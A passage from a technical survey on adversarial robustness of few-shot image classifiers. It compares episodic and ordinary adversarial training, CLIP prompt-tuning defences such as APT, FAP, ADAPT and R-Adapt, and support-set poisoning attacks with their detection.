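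RESISTANCE has the best clean and robust accuracy in the 5-shot comparison. Under AutoAttack, it beats GR by 2.9 points on miniImageNet and 7.9 on CIFAR-FS. In 1-shot tasks, it leads by 1.1 and 5.8 points. In the ablation on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the all-class branch alone reaches 45.84% under AutoAttack. Combining the two branches raises this to 53.07%, and the shared perturbations and the learning-rate adjustment together add another 5.7 points.

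Dong and colleagues also tried combining two branches of the same kind. Two all-class branches reached 51.17% and two episodic ones 46.33%, against 58.76% for one all-class and one episodic branch. Pairing and weight averaging therefore seem to help by themselves, but more than seven points depend on mixing the two kinds of training.

Other ways of combining the two learners did worse. Averaging their predictions gave 51.73%, and training a new network to imitate the features of both gave 54.85%. Concatenating their feature vectors gave 72.06% clean accuracy but only 32.83% robust accuracy. As with distribution calibration, a head fitted to clean images seems to have relied on features that are informative but easy to attack.

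Dong and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for the original dispute, though their purpose was to check that a larger single network couldn't match RESISTANCE. The experiment compares the two kinds of training on identical backbones, with 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks and AutoAttack.

| Backbone | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Episodes | 68.57% | 45.65% |
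| ResNet-18 | All base classes | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | Episodes | 72.44% | 49.85% |
| ResNet-34 | All base classes | 69.92% | 53.61% |
| ResNet-12 | RESISTANCE | 74.83% | 58.76% |

Episodic training is about 2.5 points more accurate on clean images, and ordinary adversarial training is three to four points more accurate under attack. The same trade-off appears within RESISTANCE, where giving the episodic branch more weight in the average raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. These differences are much smaller than either side had reported, and they come from one group and one dataset. But if the two kinds of training do have complementary strengths, the claims that episodes are necessary and that they are harmful are both wrong.

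### Training time

Subramanya and Pirsiavash also recommend ordinary adversarial training because it takes less compute. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on four graphics cards with both adversarial querying and their own method. Adversarial querying took 1.7 hours per epoch for 60 epochs, about 100 hours in total. Their method took 0.36 hours per epoch but needed 250 epochs, about 90 hours in total, so it saved only about a tenth of the time.

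Reusing the backbone saves even more training time. Dong, Wang and colleagues point out that one ordinary backbone serves both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks, whereas episodic methods usually train a separate model for each. Someone who needs both would then spend about 200 hours on adversarial querying instead of 90 hours on ordinary training.

Episodic training can also be done with less compute. *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an episodic method that needs half as many epochs of adversarial training as adversarial querying, and reports robust accuracy 2.88 points higher for MetaOptNet on 5-shot miniImageNet. The choice of attack during training affects compute even more. Dong and colleagues measured the time to train ResNet-12 on miniImageNet with the usual multi-step attack and with N-FGSM, a single-step attack that starts from added noise. They report accuracy on 5-shot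 tasks under AutoAttack.

| Method | Multi-step: hours, robust accuracy | Single-step: hours, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAML | 15.6 h, 36.12% | 4.8 h, 34.53% |
| GR | 10.7 h, 47.59% | 3.1 h, 44.71% |
| RESISTANCE | 16.9 h, 50.52% | 5.3 h, 50.35% |

With multi-step attacks, GR takes about a third less time to train than R-MAML or RESISTANCE. But single-step RESISTANCE takes half as long as multi-step GR and is more robust, so speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid episodic training.

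Ordinary training also has the practical advantage of letting a model's owner use methods from conventional robustness research without redesigning them. Subramanya and Pirsiavash demonstrated this with *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the range of values that each layer can produce under any permitted change. Training on those ranges produces a network whose answers one can sometimes guarantee. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, the calibrated centroid had 37.72% clean accuracy, 28.12% accuracy under PGD, and a guaranteed accuracy of 23.25%. The guaranteed accuracy is barely better than guessing, and the method lowers clean accuracy by about eleven points, but the guarantee covers every attack within the budget.

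### Work since 2024

No later work seems to have repeated the comparison between episodic and ordinary adversarial training on standard few-shot tasks. *ANROT-HELANet* proposes a new way of aggregating class features, based on the Hellinger distance between probability distributions, and reports resilience to perturbations up to ε = 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the usual 8/255, and a claim of robustness to perturbations this large is convincing only if it has been tested with especially strong attacks. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different shortage, in which a classifier faces a succession of new attacks and gets only a few attacked examples of each.

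Recent work on large pretrained models has returned to training on episodes. Yang, Liu and Wei (2024), in *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs*, adapt a pretrained vision transformer by attacking the query images of episodes, much as adversarial querying does. They compute the attacks from the loss on the five-way task and avoid a loss over all the training classes, because an attack computed from an image's true label can leave a trace of that label in the altered pixels. A network may then learn to classify by the trace instead of the image. Yang and colleagues expect episodes to prevent this because the labels change from one episode to the next. Subramanya and Pirsiavash had argued that these changing labels are why episodes teach a network too little.

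## The view that large pretrained models are the better starting point

The learners compared so far were trained only on images from a few dozen or a few hundred base classes, while CLIP was trained on about 400 million images paired with text. A model trained on most of the things people photograph should need fewer labelled images, and few classes should be new to it. Much of the recent work on few-shot robustness therefore starts from CLIP.

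CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which put images and sentences in the same feature space. To classify an image, it puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", computes the text feature $t_c$, and compares it with the image feature $z(x)$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z(x), t_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The text features do the job of ProtoNet's prototypes, except that they come from words. The wildlife inspector could type in the names of the five parrot species and start sorting listings before collecting a single reference photograph. The 25 photographs would then only refine a classifier that already works.

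With CLIP, parrots are no longer strictly novel classes, because the model has probably seen captioned pictures of them. Researchers also now usually take one to 16 labelled images of every class in a dataset, which for ImageNet means 1,000 classes. Random guessing is then right 0.1% of the time, compared with 20% in a 5-way task, so a robust accuracy of 10% is a much better result than it would be there.

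Pretraining on so much data does not make CLIP robust. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP, given only class names, averaged 59.60% accuracy across ten datasets on clean images and 2.29% under ten-step PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual perturbation budget. It also reports that another version of CLIP scored 0.0% at 4/255 on all eight datasets tested.

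### Making the image encoder robust first

TeCoA and FARE are two ways of fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. TeCoA trains the encoder so that an attacked image still matches the text feature of its correct class. This is ordinary adversarial training, with text features in place of an output layer. FARE needs no labels, and trains the encoder to give attacked images features like those of their clean versions. Both amount to robust transfer on a much larger scale. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods after training each for two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

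Adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on clean images. Over 16 datasets, Nie and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 69.8% for the original CLIP, 56.2% after FARE and 49.6% after TeCoA.

The robustness also varies widely between datasets. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tested a TeCoA encoder with handwritten prompts on 11 datasets, using 100-step PGD at 4/255. It averaged 33.67% clean and 10.79% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 43.61% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but 8.93% on flower species and 0.99% on car models. Telling parrot species apart is more like the flower and car tasks, although choosing among five species is easier than choosing among a hundred flowers.

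### Learning a prompt from attacked images

Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that training can adjust, and leaves both encoders frozen. There are few numbers to learn, so a handful of labelled images has less opportunity to cause overfitting. Adversarial prompt tuning attacks those images during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the general objective as

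$$\min_{P_v, P_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(I(x+\delta, P_v),\, T(y, P_t)\big)\right]$$

where $I$ and $T$ are the frozen image and text encoders, and $P_v$ and $P_t$ are the learned vectors added to the image and text inputs. The labelled images here are the support set, so this is the approach that failed when Goldblum and colleagues adapted an undefended MAML to attacked support images.

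The simplest version is APT, which learns only a text prompt. Li, Guan and colleagues introduced it in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024), after finding that both attacks and defences were sensitive to the prompt's wording. A text prompt can move the boundaries between classes, as moving a prototype does in ProtoNet, but it can't change how far a given alteration of the pixels shifts the image's features. That depends on the image encoder, which is a reason to start from a robust one.

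Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, also adjust the image side. Their method, FAP, adds learned vectors to the input of the image encoder and uses a small projection to turn them into vectors for the text encoder, so the two prompts change together. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of the labelled images and attack them against the current prompts.
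2. Run the clean and the attacked images through the image encoder with its prompt, and the class names through the text encoder with its own.
3. Compute the loss from both versions of each image.
4. Update the prompts and the projection, leaving the encoders alone.

Besides rewarding the right class, the loss makes an image's match with the text features consistent before and after the attack, and it encourages the clean and attacked image features to differ. The auxiliary classifier in Dong and colleagues' GR has a purpose similar to this second aim, which may seem odd in a defence. Because the text prompt is trained on attacked images, the class descriptions can also adapt to how the encoder represents those images.

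Zhou and colleagues report matching the best zero-shot robustness with 1% of the training data. For ImageNet, that is still about 13,000 images, which is few per class but far more than the inspector has.

Later methods are meant to keep the prompt from overfitting to the few labelled images. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) uses the frozen CLIP as a guide during training. It reports average ImageNet gains of 16.91 points in clean accuracy and 7.51 points in robust accuracy across different numbers of shots. *MoAPT* (2025) learns several prompts and a small router that weights them differently for each image.

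### Adversarial low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can change the encoder itself, which a text prompt can't. Yang and colleagues' adversarial meta-tuning is the closest of these methods to the standard few-shot problem, because it trains on episodes and attacks their query images. It also perturbs the model's weights during training. It factors each weight matrix into singular vectors (the directions the matrix acts on) and singular values (how strongly it stretches each direction), then perturbs both. Training at several attack strengths produces a pool of adapters, some more robust than others, which the method merges when a new task arrives.

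Yang and colleagues aim to handle tasks from a different domain than the training data. On such tasks, they report improvements over earlier methods of up to 12.92% on clean images and up to 49.72% on attacked ones. These are the largest gains across three benchmarks, so the typical gain could be much smaller.

When data is plentiful, training only low-rank weights seems to give nearly as much robustness as training the whole model. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Updating all 85 million parameters gave 50.25% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and updating 9 million LoRA parameters gave 48.63%.

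### ADAPT and classes without labelled images

CLIP can classify images of a class from its name, without any support images, which allows a test that was impossible with ProtoNet. Chen and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two groups, tuned a prompt on 16 attacked images per class from the first group, and tested it on both. They call the groups "base" and "new", but "tuned" and "held-out" are clearer, because the base classes have only 16 labelled images each and the new classes have none. In the inspector's case, the five photographed species would be tuned classes, and a sixth species added to the list by name alone would be a held-out class.

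The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, averaged over 11 datasets. All the methods start from a TeCoA encoder.

| Method | Tuned, 4/255 | Held-out, 4/255 | Tuned, 1/255 | Held-out, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 44.51% / 14.62% | 42.16% / 16.14% | 54.38% / 40.07% | 55.57% / 41.64% |
| APT | 58.62% / 27.40% | 30.13% / 10.96% | 71.45% / 55.30% | 43.97% / 31.68% |
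| ADAPT | 60.04% / 27.48% | 38.98% / 15.65% | 72.81% / 57.91% | 51.03% / 38.03% |
| FAP | 58.00% / 27.96% | 39.77% / 16.17% | 72.36% / 57.27% | 56.62% / 43.34% |
| ADAPT, image and text prompts | 56.82% / 28.52% | 41.39% / 17.76% | 72.18% / 56.56% | 61.21% / 45.89% |

At 4/255, APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the tuned classes but loses a third of it on the held-out ones. During training, the loss on attacked images stays level or falls for the tuned classes but rises for the held-out ones. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs, so a poor choice of settings doesn't explain it.

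They blame shortcuts, meaning features that separate the tuned classes under attack but don't carry over to other classes. Their toy example has one meaningful feature and one shortcut. The two tuned classes lie around (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), so the second feature, the shortcut, separates them more widely. A classifier that gives the shortcut twice the weight of the meaningful feature scores the first class at 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, which is well above zero and therefore correct. For the held-out classes the shortcut is reversed, and the first class lies around (1.5, −3). The same classifier scores it at 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 and misclassifies it even without an attack. A classifier that used only the meaningful feature would be right both times. The example makes the idea clear, but the reversal is built into it, so it can't show that real prompts fail for this reason.

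ADAPT trains a second kind of prompt, a *decoy*, to pick up the shortcuts. With $t_d$ for the text features from the decoy, $t$ for those from the prompt that will be used, and $t_H$ for those from the handwritten prompt, the two losses are

$$L_{decoy} = L_{ce}(x+\delta, t_d, y) + \alpha \cos(t_d, t_H)$$

$$L_{target} = L_{ce}(x+\delta, t, y) + \beta \|t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar{t}, \bar{t}_d)$$

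where $L_{ce}$ is the classification loss, a bar means the average over classes, and δ is an attack on the target prompt. The decoy has to classify attacked images while staying unlike the handwritten prompt, which pushes it towards whatever else separates the tuned classes. The target prompt has to classify the same images while staying close to the handwritten prompt and at right angles to the decoy. Training uses two decoys, updates one of them at random in each step, and discards both at the end.

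Both restraints on the target prompt improve robustness. When Chen and colleagues remove the last term, which lets the decoys influence the target prompt, robust accuracy on held-out classes at 4/255 falls from 15.65% to 13.16%. When they instead remove the term that ties the target prompt to the handwritten one, accuracy falls to 12.54%. APT, which has neither restraint, scores 10.96%. Removing the decoy pool gives 14.75%, which is puzzling because it should leave the target prompt with the same loss as removing the last term. Either Chen and colleagues kept a single decoy in that test, or separate runs differ by more than a point.

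A dataset of textures provides some direct evidence for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to find the part of CLIP's image features that is most useful for the tuned classes, then classified images with either that part or the remainder. The first part gave 15.74% robust accuracy on tuned classes and 10.65% on held-out ones, while the remainder gave 9.78% and 14.98%. So, at least on this dataset, the features that help most with the tuned classes under attack can be less useful than the remainder for other classes.

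However, ADAPT mostly undoes harm that prompt tuning caused. With text prompts alone, it is still slightly less robust on held-out classes than the handwritten prompt at both budgets. Adding image prompts puts it 1.6 points ahead at 4/255. The paper's theorem has the same limitation, because it covers only images of held-out classes that the handwritten prompt already classifies correctly with some margin. It guarantees that ADAPT also classifies these images correctly, whatever values the shortcut features take, if the target prompt is close enough to the handwritten one and relies little enough on those features.

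A stronger attack, which uses the decoys to choose which wrong classes to target, reduced ADAPT's robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62% on tuned classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on held-out ones.

### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

The largest reported gains at one shot come from a method that starts with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed prompt can't suit every attacked image, so their method generates a new one for each image. It first takes the text features of a generic template, which they call the anchor. A small network turns these into a visual prompt, which the image encoder uses to compute the image's features. A second small network uses those features to adjust the text prompt. The new text features produce a new visual prompt, the encoder runs again, and the method compares the final image and text features. More rounds are possible, but one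 is enough in practice.

The method does all this for 32 randomly altered views of the image, such as crops. Views that resemble their nearest neighbours in feature space get more weight in the final answer. Training attacks the labelled images with two-step PGD at 1/255 and minimises

$$L = L_{ce} + \Big[\max_{c \ne y} \ell_c - \ell_y + 1\Big]_+ + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{clean} \,\|\, p_{adv}\big)$$

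where $\ell_c$ is the score of class $c$ for the attacked image. The middle term penalises the model unless the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. The last one pulls the predictions for the attacked image towards those for the clean image.

Liu and colleagues tested few-shot learning on 11 datasets using 100-step PGD attacks at 1/255. With one labelled image per class, earlier prompt-tuning methods averaged about 2.43% robust accuracy, while closed-loop prompting reached 41.13%. They attribute this one-shot result to the anchor. With 16 images per class, closed-loop prompting had higher robust accuracy than FAP (65.08% vs. 34.61%) and higher clean accuracy (72.67% vs. 65.32%).

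Their own ablations point to the random views instead. On the texture dataset DTD, at 4/255, robust accuracy depends on the number of views as follows:

| Views per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 10.26% | 19.44% | 47.21% | 46.63% | 47.34% |

A version without the anchor or either small network, but presumably still with 32 views, kept 84.46% accuracy on Caltech101 at 1/255, compared with 92.01% for the complete method. Using the loop instead of a single pass through the same components added less than a percentage point on each dataset.

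*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why cropped or flipped views of an image help against attacks. An attacker normally designs a perturbation for one exact arrangement of pixels. Cropping or flipping the image shifts that arrangement, so the perturbation no longer fits exactly, and some views still look like the right class. But an attacker who knows about the views can use *expectation over transformation*, which averages the gradient over several randomly drawn views at each step to design a perturbation that works for many of them at once.

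Liu and colleagues ran that attack on their 16-shot models, with the budget still at 1/255:

| Method and attack | Caltech101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop prompting, ordinary PGD | 92.01% | 57.57% |
| Closed-loop prompting, gradient averaged over four draws | 60.37% | 19.28% |
| FAP, ordinary PGD | 67.33% | 31.33% |

Averaging removes a third of closed-loop prompting's robust accuracy on Caltech101 and two thirds on DTD, leaving it behind FAP on both. The comparison is reasonably fair, since FAP doesn't use random views and averaging would not help an attacker against it. Because closed-loop prompting remains ahead of R-TPT (57.44% and 17.31% in the same few-shot test), Liu and colleagues conclude that their gain isn't an artefact of misleading gradients. But R-TPT has the same weakness, since it adapts its prompt to many random views of each test image.

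They did not report this attack for one-shot models. If accuracy fell in the same proportions as on these two datasets, the 41.13% would drop to between 14% and 27%. That would still be well above 2.43%, but this range is a guess from two datasets, and averaging over more than four draws might lower it further.

### R-Adapt and the first layers of the encoder

To find where in the encoder the robustness of TeCoA and FARE is located, Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder, from the input onwards, with the corresponding parts of a robust one. On Caltech256, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors with FARE's version raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, close to the maximum. On flower species, which FARE had not been fine-tuned on, replacing deeper layers gradually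 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had relied on a similar finding from transfer learning when they froze MAML's early layers.

The robust model's first layers are unusual. The patch layer responds more to coarse shapes than to fine detail, where much of an attacker's change tends to be, and the first attention module's output barely depends on the image. Nie and colleagues compared that output for a plain white image with the output for 500 random images, and the average similarity was 0.95 in the robust model and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

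R-Adapt imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly with a filter that removes fine detail, then replaces the output $h$ of the first attention module with

$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h$$

where $A$ is a fixed *anchor*, the module's output for a plain white image. When the anchor comes from a robust model, β is 0, so the module adds the same thing for every image, and information about the image reaches later layers only by the connection that bypasses it. The version that needs no training takes the anchor from ordinary CLIP and sets α to 1.2 and β to −0.8. A third version, R-Adapt⁺, adjusts the anchor on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images.

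Averaged over 16 datasets, the untrained version had 66.2% clean accuracy and 48.4% accuracy under the attack Nie and colleagues call AutoAttack, at 4/255. R-Adapt⁺ had 67.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy, and TeCoA had 49.6% and 48.2%. Blurring and the anchor work much better together than separately. In an ablation on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 57.5% with blurring alone, 44.2% with the anchor alone, and 82.5% with both.

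These robustness figures are probably too high. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, but PGD at the same budget reduces the untrained version's accuracy further, to 39.2%. TeCoA loses only 1.4 points between clean images and the attack at 4/255, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack at that budget lowered a large TeCoA encoder's accuracy by about 14 points on both tuned and held-out classes. The layer replacements used the same kind of attack as these figures, so deeper layers might matter more under a stronger one.

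R-Adapt is also a zero-shot method so far, since Nie and colleagues gave it class names but no support images. Adding a few-shot head or a learned prompt could give the inspector, who can't fine-tune on 1.28 million images, a starting point that needs little training. But this adaptation might bring back the fragile features that the anchor suppresses.

### How much the encoder contributes

Encoders can be roughly compared using results for FAP, which Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each tested on tuned and held-out classes. Both groups used 11 datasets, 16 images per tuned class, ten epochs and 100-step PGD at 1/255. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, FAP had 38.05% robust accuracy on tuned classes and 21.86% on held-out ones. With TeCoA's encoder, the figures were 57.27% and 43.34%. The training attacks differed slightly, but most of the gap must come from the encoder. TeCoA with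 a handwritten prompt already had 41.64% on held-out classes, so FAP added less than two points there.

Encoder size matters as well. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests at 4/255 on ten of the datasets with a larger TeCoA encoder. With a handwritten prompt, robust accuracy on held-out classes rose from 14.90% with the small encoder to 40.04% with the large one. The best learned prompt for the large encoder reached 40.83%, while APT again did worse than the handwritten prompt, at 32.47%.

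Labelled images help with the classes used in tuning. With the large encoder and 16 images per class, ADAPT raised robust accuracy on those classes from 35.48% to 61.22%. If the inspector has reference photographs of a species, tuning on attacked versions of them can therefore make a robust encoder much more accurate under attack. For a species known only by name, a robust encoder with a handwritten prompt is nearly as good as anything tested, and APT is worse.

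Sixteen images per class is a lot for few-shot learning, though, and the benefit shrinks with fewer. When Chen and colleagues gave the small encoder one image per class, ADAPT's average robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 1.9 points higher than the handwritten prompt's 10.79%. On ImageNet, even 16 images per class, 16,000 in all, raised robust accuracy only from 10.14% to 12.02%. An ordinary encoder does worse. With one image per class, earlier prompt-tuning methods averaged 2.43% at the much easier budget of 1/255, about the same as CLIP with no defence. A model can still learn only limited robustness from a small support set, and a robust encoder helps mainly because the model has less robustness left to learn from those images.

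It is harder to say whether new classes still cause trouble, because none of these tests used classes that had been kept out of CLIP's pretraining. ImageNet, which TeCoA trains on, also contains many dog breeds and everyday objects, so its good results on Caltech101 partly reflect familiar classes. APT's losses show that robustness learned from a few classes can still fail on others, even when the model has probably seen them in pretraining. A fairer test of the inspector's problem would use species absent from both kinds of training, with five photographs of each and a perturbation budget of 8/255, whereas the prompt-tuning tests stop at 4/255. None of these methods comes with a guarantee, unlike the certified adaptation developed for pretrained models whose support images an attacker may alter.

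## The view that the support set must be defended too

Every defence so far protects a classifier whose support images are what their owner thinks they are. Critics of the query-only attacker doubt that this holds in many settings where people would use few-shot learning. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a user who downloads a few images of each class from the internet. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* warns that the data for a new task often comes from unvetted sources. If the museum has no photographs of one of the five parrot species, the wildlife inspector may take them from a photo-sharing site, where anyone, including a dealer, can upload pictures.

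An altered support image would also suit the dealer better than an altered listing. An attack on a query makes the classifier mislabel only that image, so the dealer has to compute a new attack for the next listing. But the classifier uses its support images for every query, so one altered support image can keep causing mistakes on later, unaltered listings for as long as it stays in the support set.

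### How far one altered image moves the boundary

With ProtoNet, the effect of an altered support image is easy to calculate. Shifting one of a class's K support features by Δ moves its prototype by Δ/K. The boundary between two classes passes through the midpoint of their prototypes, which moves half as far:

$$\frac{(c_A + \Delta/K) + c_B}{2} = \frac{c_A + c_B}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2K}$$

The midpoint therefore moves by Δ/2 with one shot and by Δ/10 with five.

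In the earlier two-dimensional example, the prototypes were at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the boundary was at 1, and a query from class A was at (0.8, 0). To get this query misclassified by changing the support set, the attacker must move the boundary 0.2 to the left. In a 1-shot task, that takes a shift of 0.4 in one support image's features. In a 5-shot task, it takes a shift of 0.4 in all five images of one class, or a shift of 2 in a single image, which is the whole distance between the prototypes. Attacking the query directly took a shift of only 0.2, so the query is the easier target. However, moving the boundary also misclassifies every other image of class A whose first feature lies between 0.8 and 1.

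Altering the support set also gives the attacker more directions in which to move features and change the prediction. Moving the query's features straight up or down had no effect because the boundary was vertical. Moving a support image's features up or down tilts the boundary. Suppose A's only support image moves from (0, 0) to (0, 0.9). The query's squared distance is then 1.45 to A's prototype and 1.44 to B's, so the prediction becomes B.

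### Adversarial support poisoning

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021), in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, introduced an attack of this kind, known as ASP. They examined it further in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022). The attacker first collects some labelled images of the task's classes, the *seed queries* $Q$, and then solves

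$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} L\left(F_{A(\theta,\, S+\delta)}(x),\, y\right)$$

where $S+\delta$ is the support set after a change $\delta_i$ to each image the attacker controls. In the query-only problem, δ was added to $x$. Here it sits inside the adaptation, and the queries stay clean.

The attack uses PGD. At each step it adapts the learner to the current support set and measures the loss on all the seed queries. It then follows the gradient back through the adaptation to the pixels of the support images. Because it optimises those images together, their small shifts can add up. The labels remain correct, so someone checking the support set would find five parrots of the right species.

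Oldewage and colleagues tested ASP on Simple CNAPS, a learner with a ProtoNet-style head and a second network that uses the support set to rescale the backbone's features for each task. They drew tasks from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which one task can have up to 500 support images. They altered 20% of the images in every class, with a perturbation limit of 5% of the pixel range, or about 13/255. For comparison, they ran a *swap attack*, which alters query images in the usual way and then puts them into the support set.

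| Images | No attack | Swap attack | ASP, new queries | ASP, seed queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Bird species | 71.4% | 50.6% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Flower species | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Sketches | 74.1% | 57.7% | 41.3% | 32.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% | 58.8% |

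The column for new queries matters most because the attack never used those images. Accuracy on aircraft fell from 78.5% to 7.2%. Sketches and digits were the most robust, much as handwritten characters were when Goldblum and colleagues attacked an undefended MAML.

These drops are larger than the ProtoNet calculation might suggest, since altering one image in five moves the prototype by only a fifth of the shift in that image's features. Simple CNAPS may be unusually vulnerable because altered support images can also change how its backbone represents every other image. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Oldewage and colleagues report similar results for MAML and ProtoNet. More likely, small pixel changes cause very large feature shifts in an undefended backbone, which would also explain why learners with such backbones scored zero when the queries were attacked.

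ASP needs seed queries, but some attacks do not. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2021), Xu, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who gets no feedback from any query. Tan, Chong and colleagues explain in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) that this attack extends PGD and raises the loss on the support images themselves. The attacker hopes that new queries will then be misclassified as well.

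### Whether the damage carries over to other tasks and models

An attacker can reuse an altered support set. Tan and colleagues altered all five support images of one class, redrawing the queries and the other four classes at random at each step of the attack. The altered images still caused misclassifications at a very high rate in new tasks that included the class, whatever the other classes were. Adding the same pixel changes to different photographs of the class worked less well. The dealer could therefore upload five altered photographs of one species and leave them for any inspector who used the same backbone.

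ASP is much weaker against a model with a different backbone. On CIFAR-100, Oldewage and colleagues altered half of the support set with a budget of 30% of the pixel range. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model they had used to compute the attack. On a second Simple CNAPS, whose ResNet18 had been trained on the same data, it fell only from 40.1% to 28.9%. The swap attack, which takes much less computation, lowered it to 29.9%. They describe this budget as mostly imperceptible, which is generous, since it is almost ten times the usual 8/255. With a budget of 10% on ImageNet, ASP lowered the second model's accuracy by less than four points.

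They tried several ways to improve the transfer. Relabelling the support images to match the target model's own predictions helped most, reducing the target's accuracy under ASP from 43.9% to 19.2%. But relabelling also strengthened the swap attack, which reduced accuracy to 21.4%, and nothing they tried made ASP significantly better than the swap attack.

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that ASP cannot be used in real life because it transfers poorly between models and attackers rarely know the inner workings of their target. This is fair for owners who train a private backbone, but less reassuring for the many people who now build few-shot classifiers on CLIP, whose weights an attacker can download. The attacker would still have to guess the head and the other support images.

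### Detecting altered support images

One way to defend the support set is to look for altered images before using them. A simple check is to set aside one of a class's five images and see whether the model classifies it correctly using the other four, but altered images pass this check more easily than genuine ones. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) tested the check with ProtoNet on miniImageNet in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*. The model classified the image set aside correctly 67.9% of the time when the support set was clean, and 99.9% of the time when PGD had altered all five images with a budget of 12/255. The attack had presumably pushed the five in the same direction, which would leave them closer together than five real photographs of a class.

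Tan and colleagues turn this closeness into a test:

1. Set aside one of the class's support images, $x'$, at random. The rest form a smaller support set $S'$.
2. Compute the classifier's scores for $x'$ using $S'$.
3. Pass the images in $S'$ through a filter $r$ that removes fine alterations, and compute the scores again.
4. Flag the support set if the scores have changed by more than a threshold.

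With $h$ for the vector of class scores, the size of the change is

$$U = \left\| h(r(S'), x') - h(S', x') \right\|_1$$

The filter makes little difference to clean images, but it breaks up a group of altered ones, because the four filtered images move back towards the real class while $x'$ stays where the attack put it. The owner can set the threshold using only clean images, for example so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean support sets.

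The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on the base classes to preserve both the pixels and the features that the classifier's backbone extracts. An earlier version that preserved only the pixels detected attacks poorly.

They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random altered support set scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For three learners on miniImageNet and CUB, the AUROC was at least 0.997 against PGD at 12/255. It ranged from 0.942 to 0.999 against a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. A cruder test, which checks only whether $x'$ gets the wrong label after filtering, scored as low as 0.326, probably because the filter often changes the scores without changing the label.

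The results are weaker when the attacker alters only one of the five images. One time in five, the altered image is the one set aside, and the filter then receives only clean images. Averaging over all five choices of which image to set aside would help. Altering one image also does less damage, as the ProtoNet calculation predicts. A more serious weakness is that these tests used only attacks aimed at the classifier. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could include it in the gradient and look for alterations that survive the filtering.

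The test is impossible in a 1-shot task, because setting aside the only image leaves nothing to classify it with. The owner could still filter each support image and check whether its features change much, as a conventional detector called feature squeezing does with test images. But this would drop the comparison between images that Tan and colleagues' method depends on, so their method cannot be used in 1-shot tasks, where one altered image moves the boundary furthest.

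Support sets can contain bad images even without an attacker. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* points out that even a tiny support set can contain mislabelled images, and proposes better ways to combine features than ProtoNet's plain average. *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes Meta-LOO, which estimates the value of each support image and can pick out noisy or unusual ones.

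### FCert

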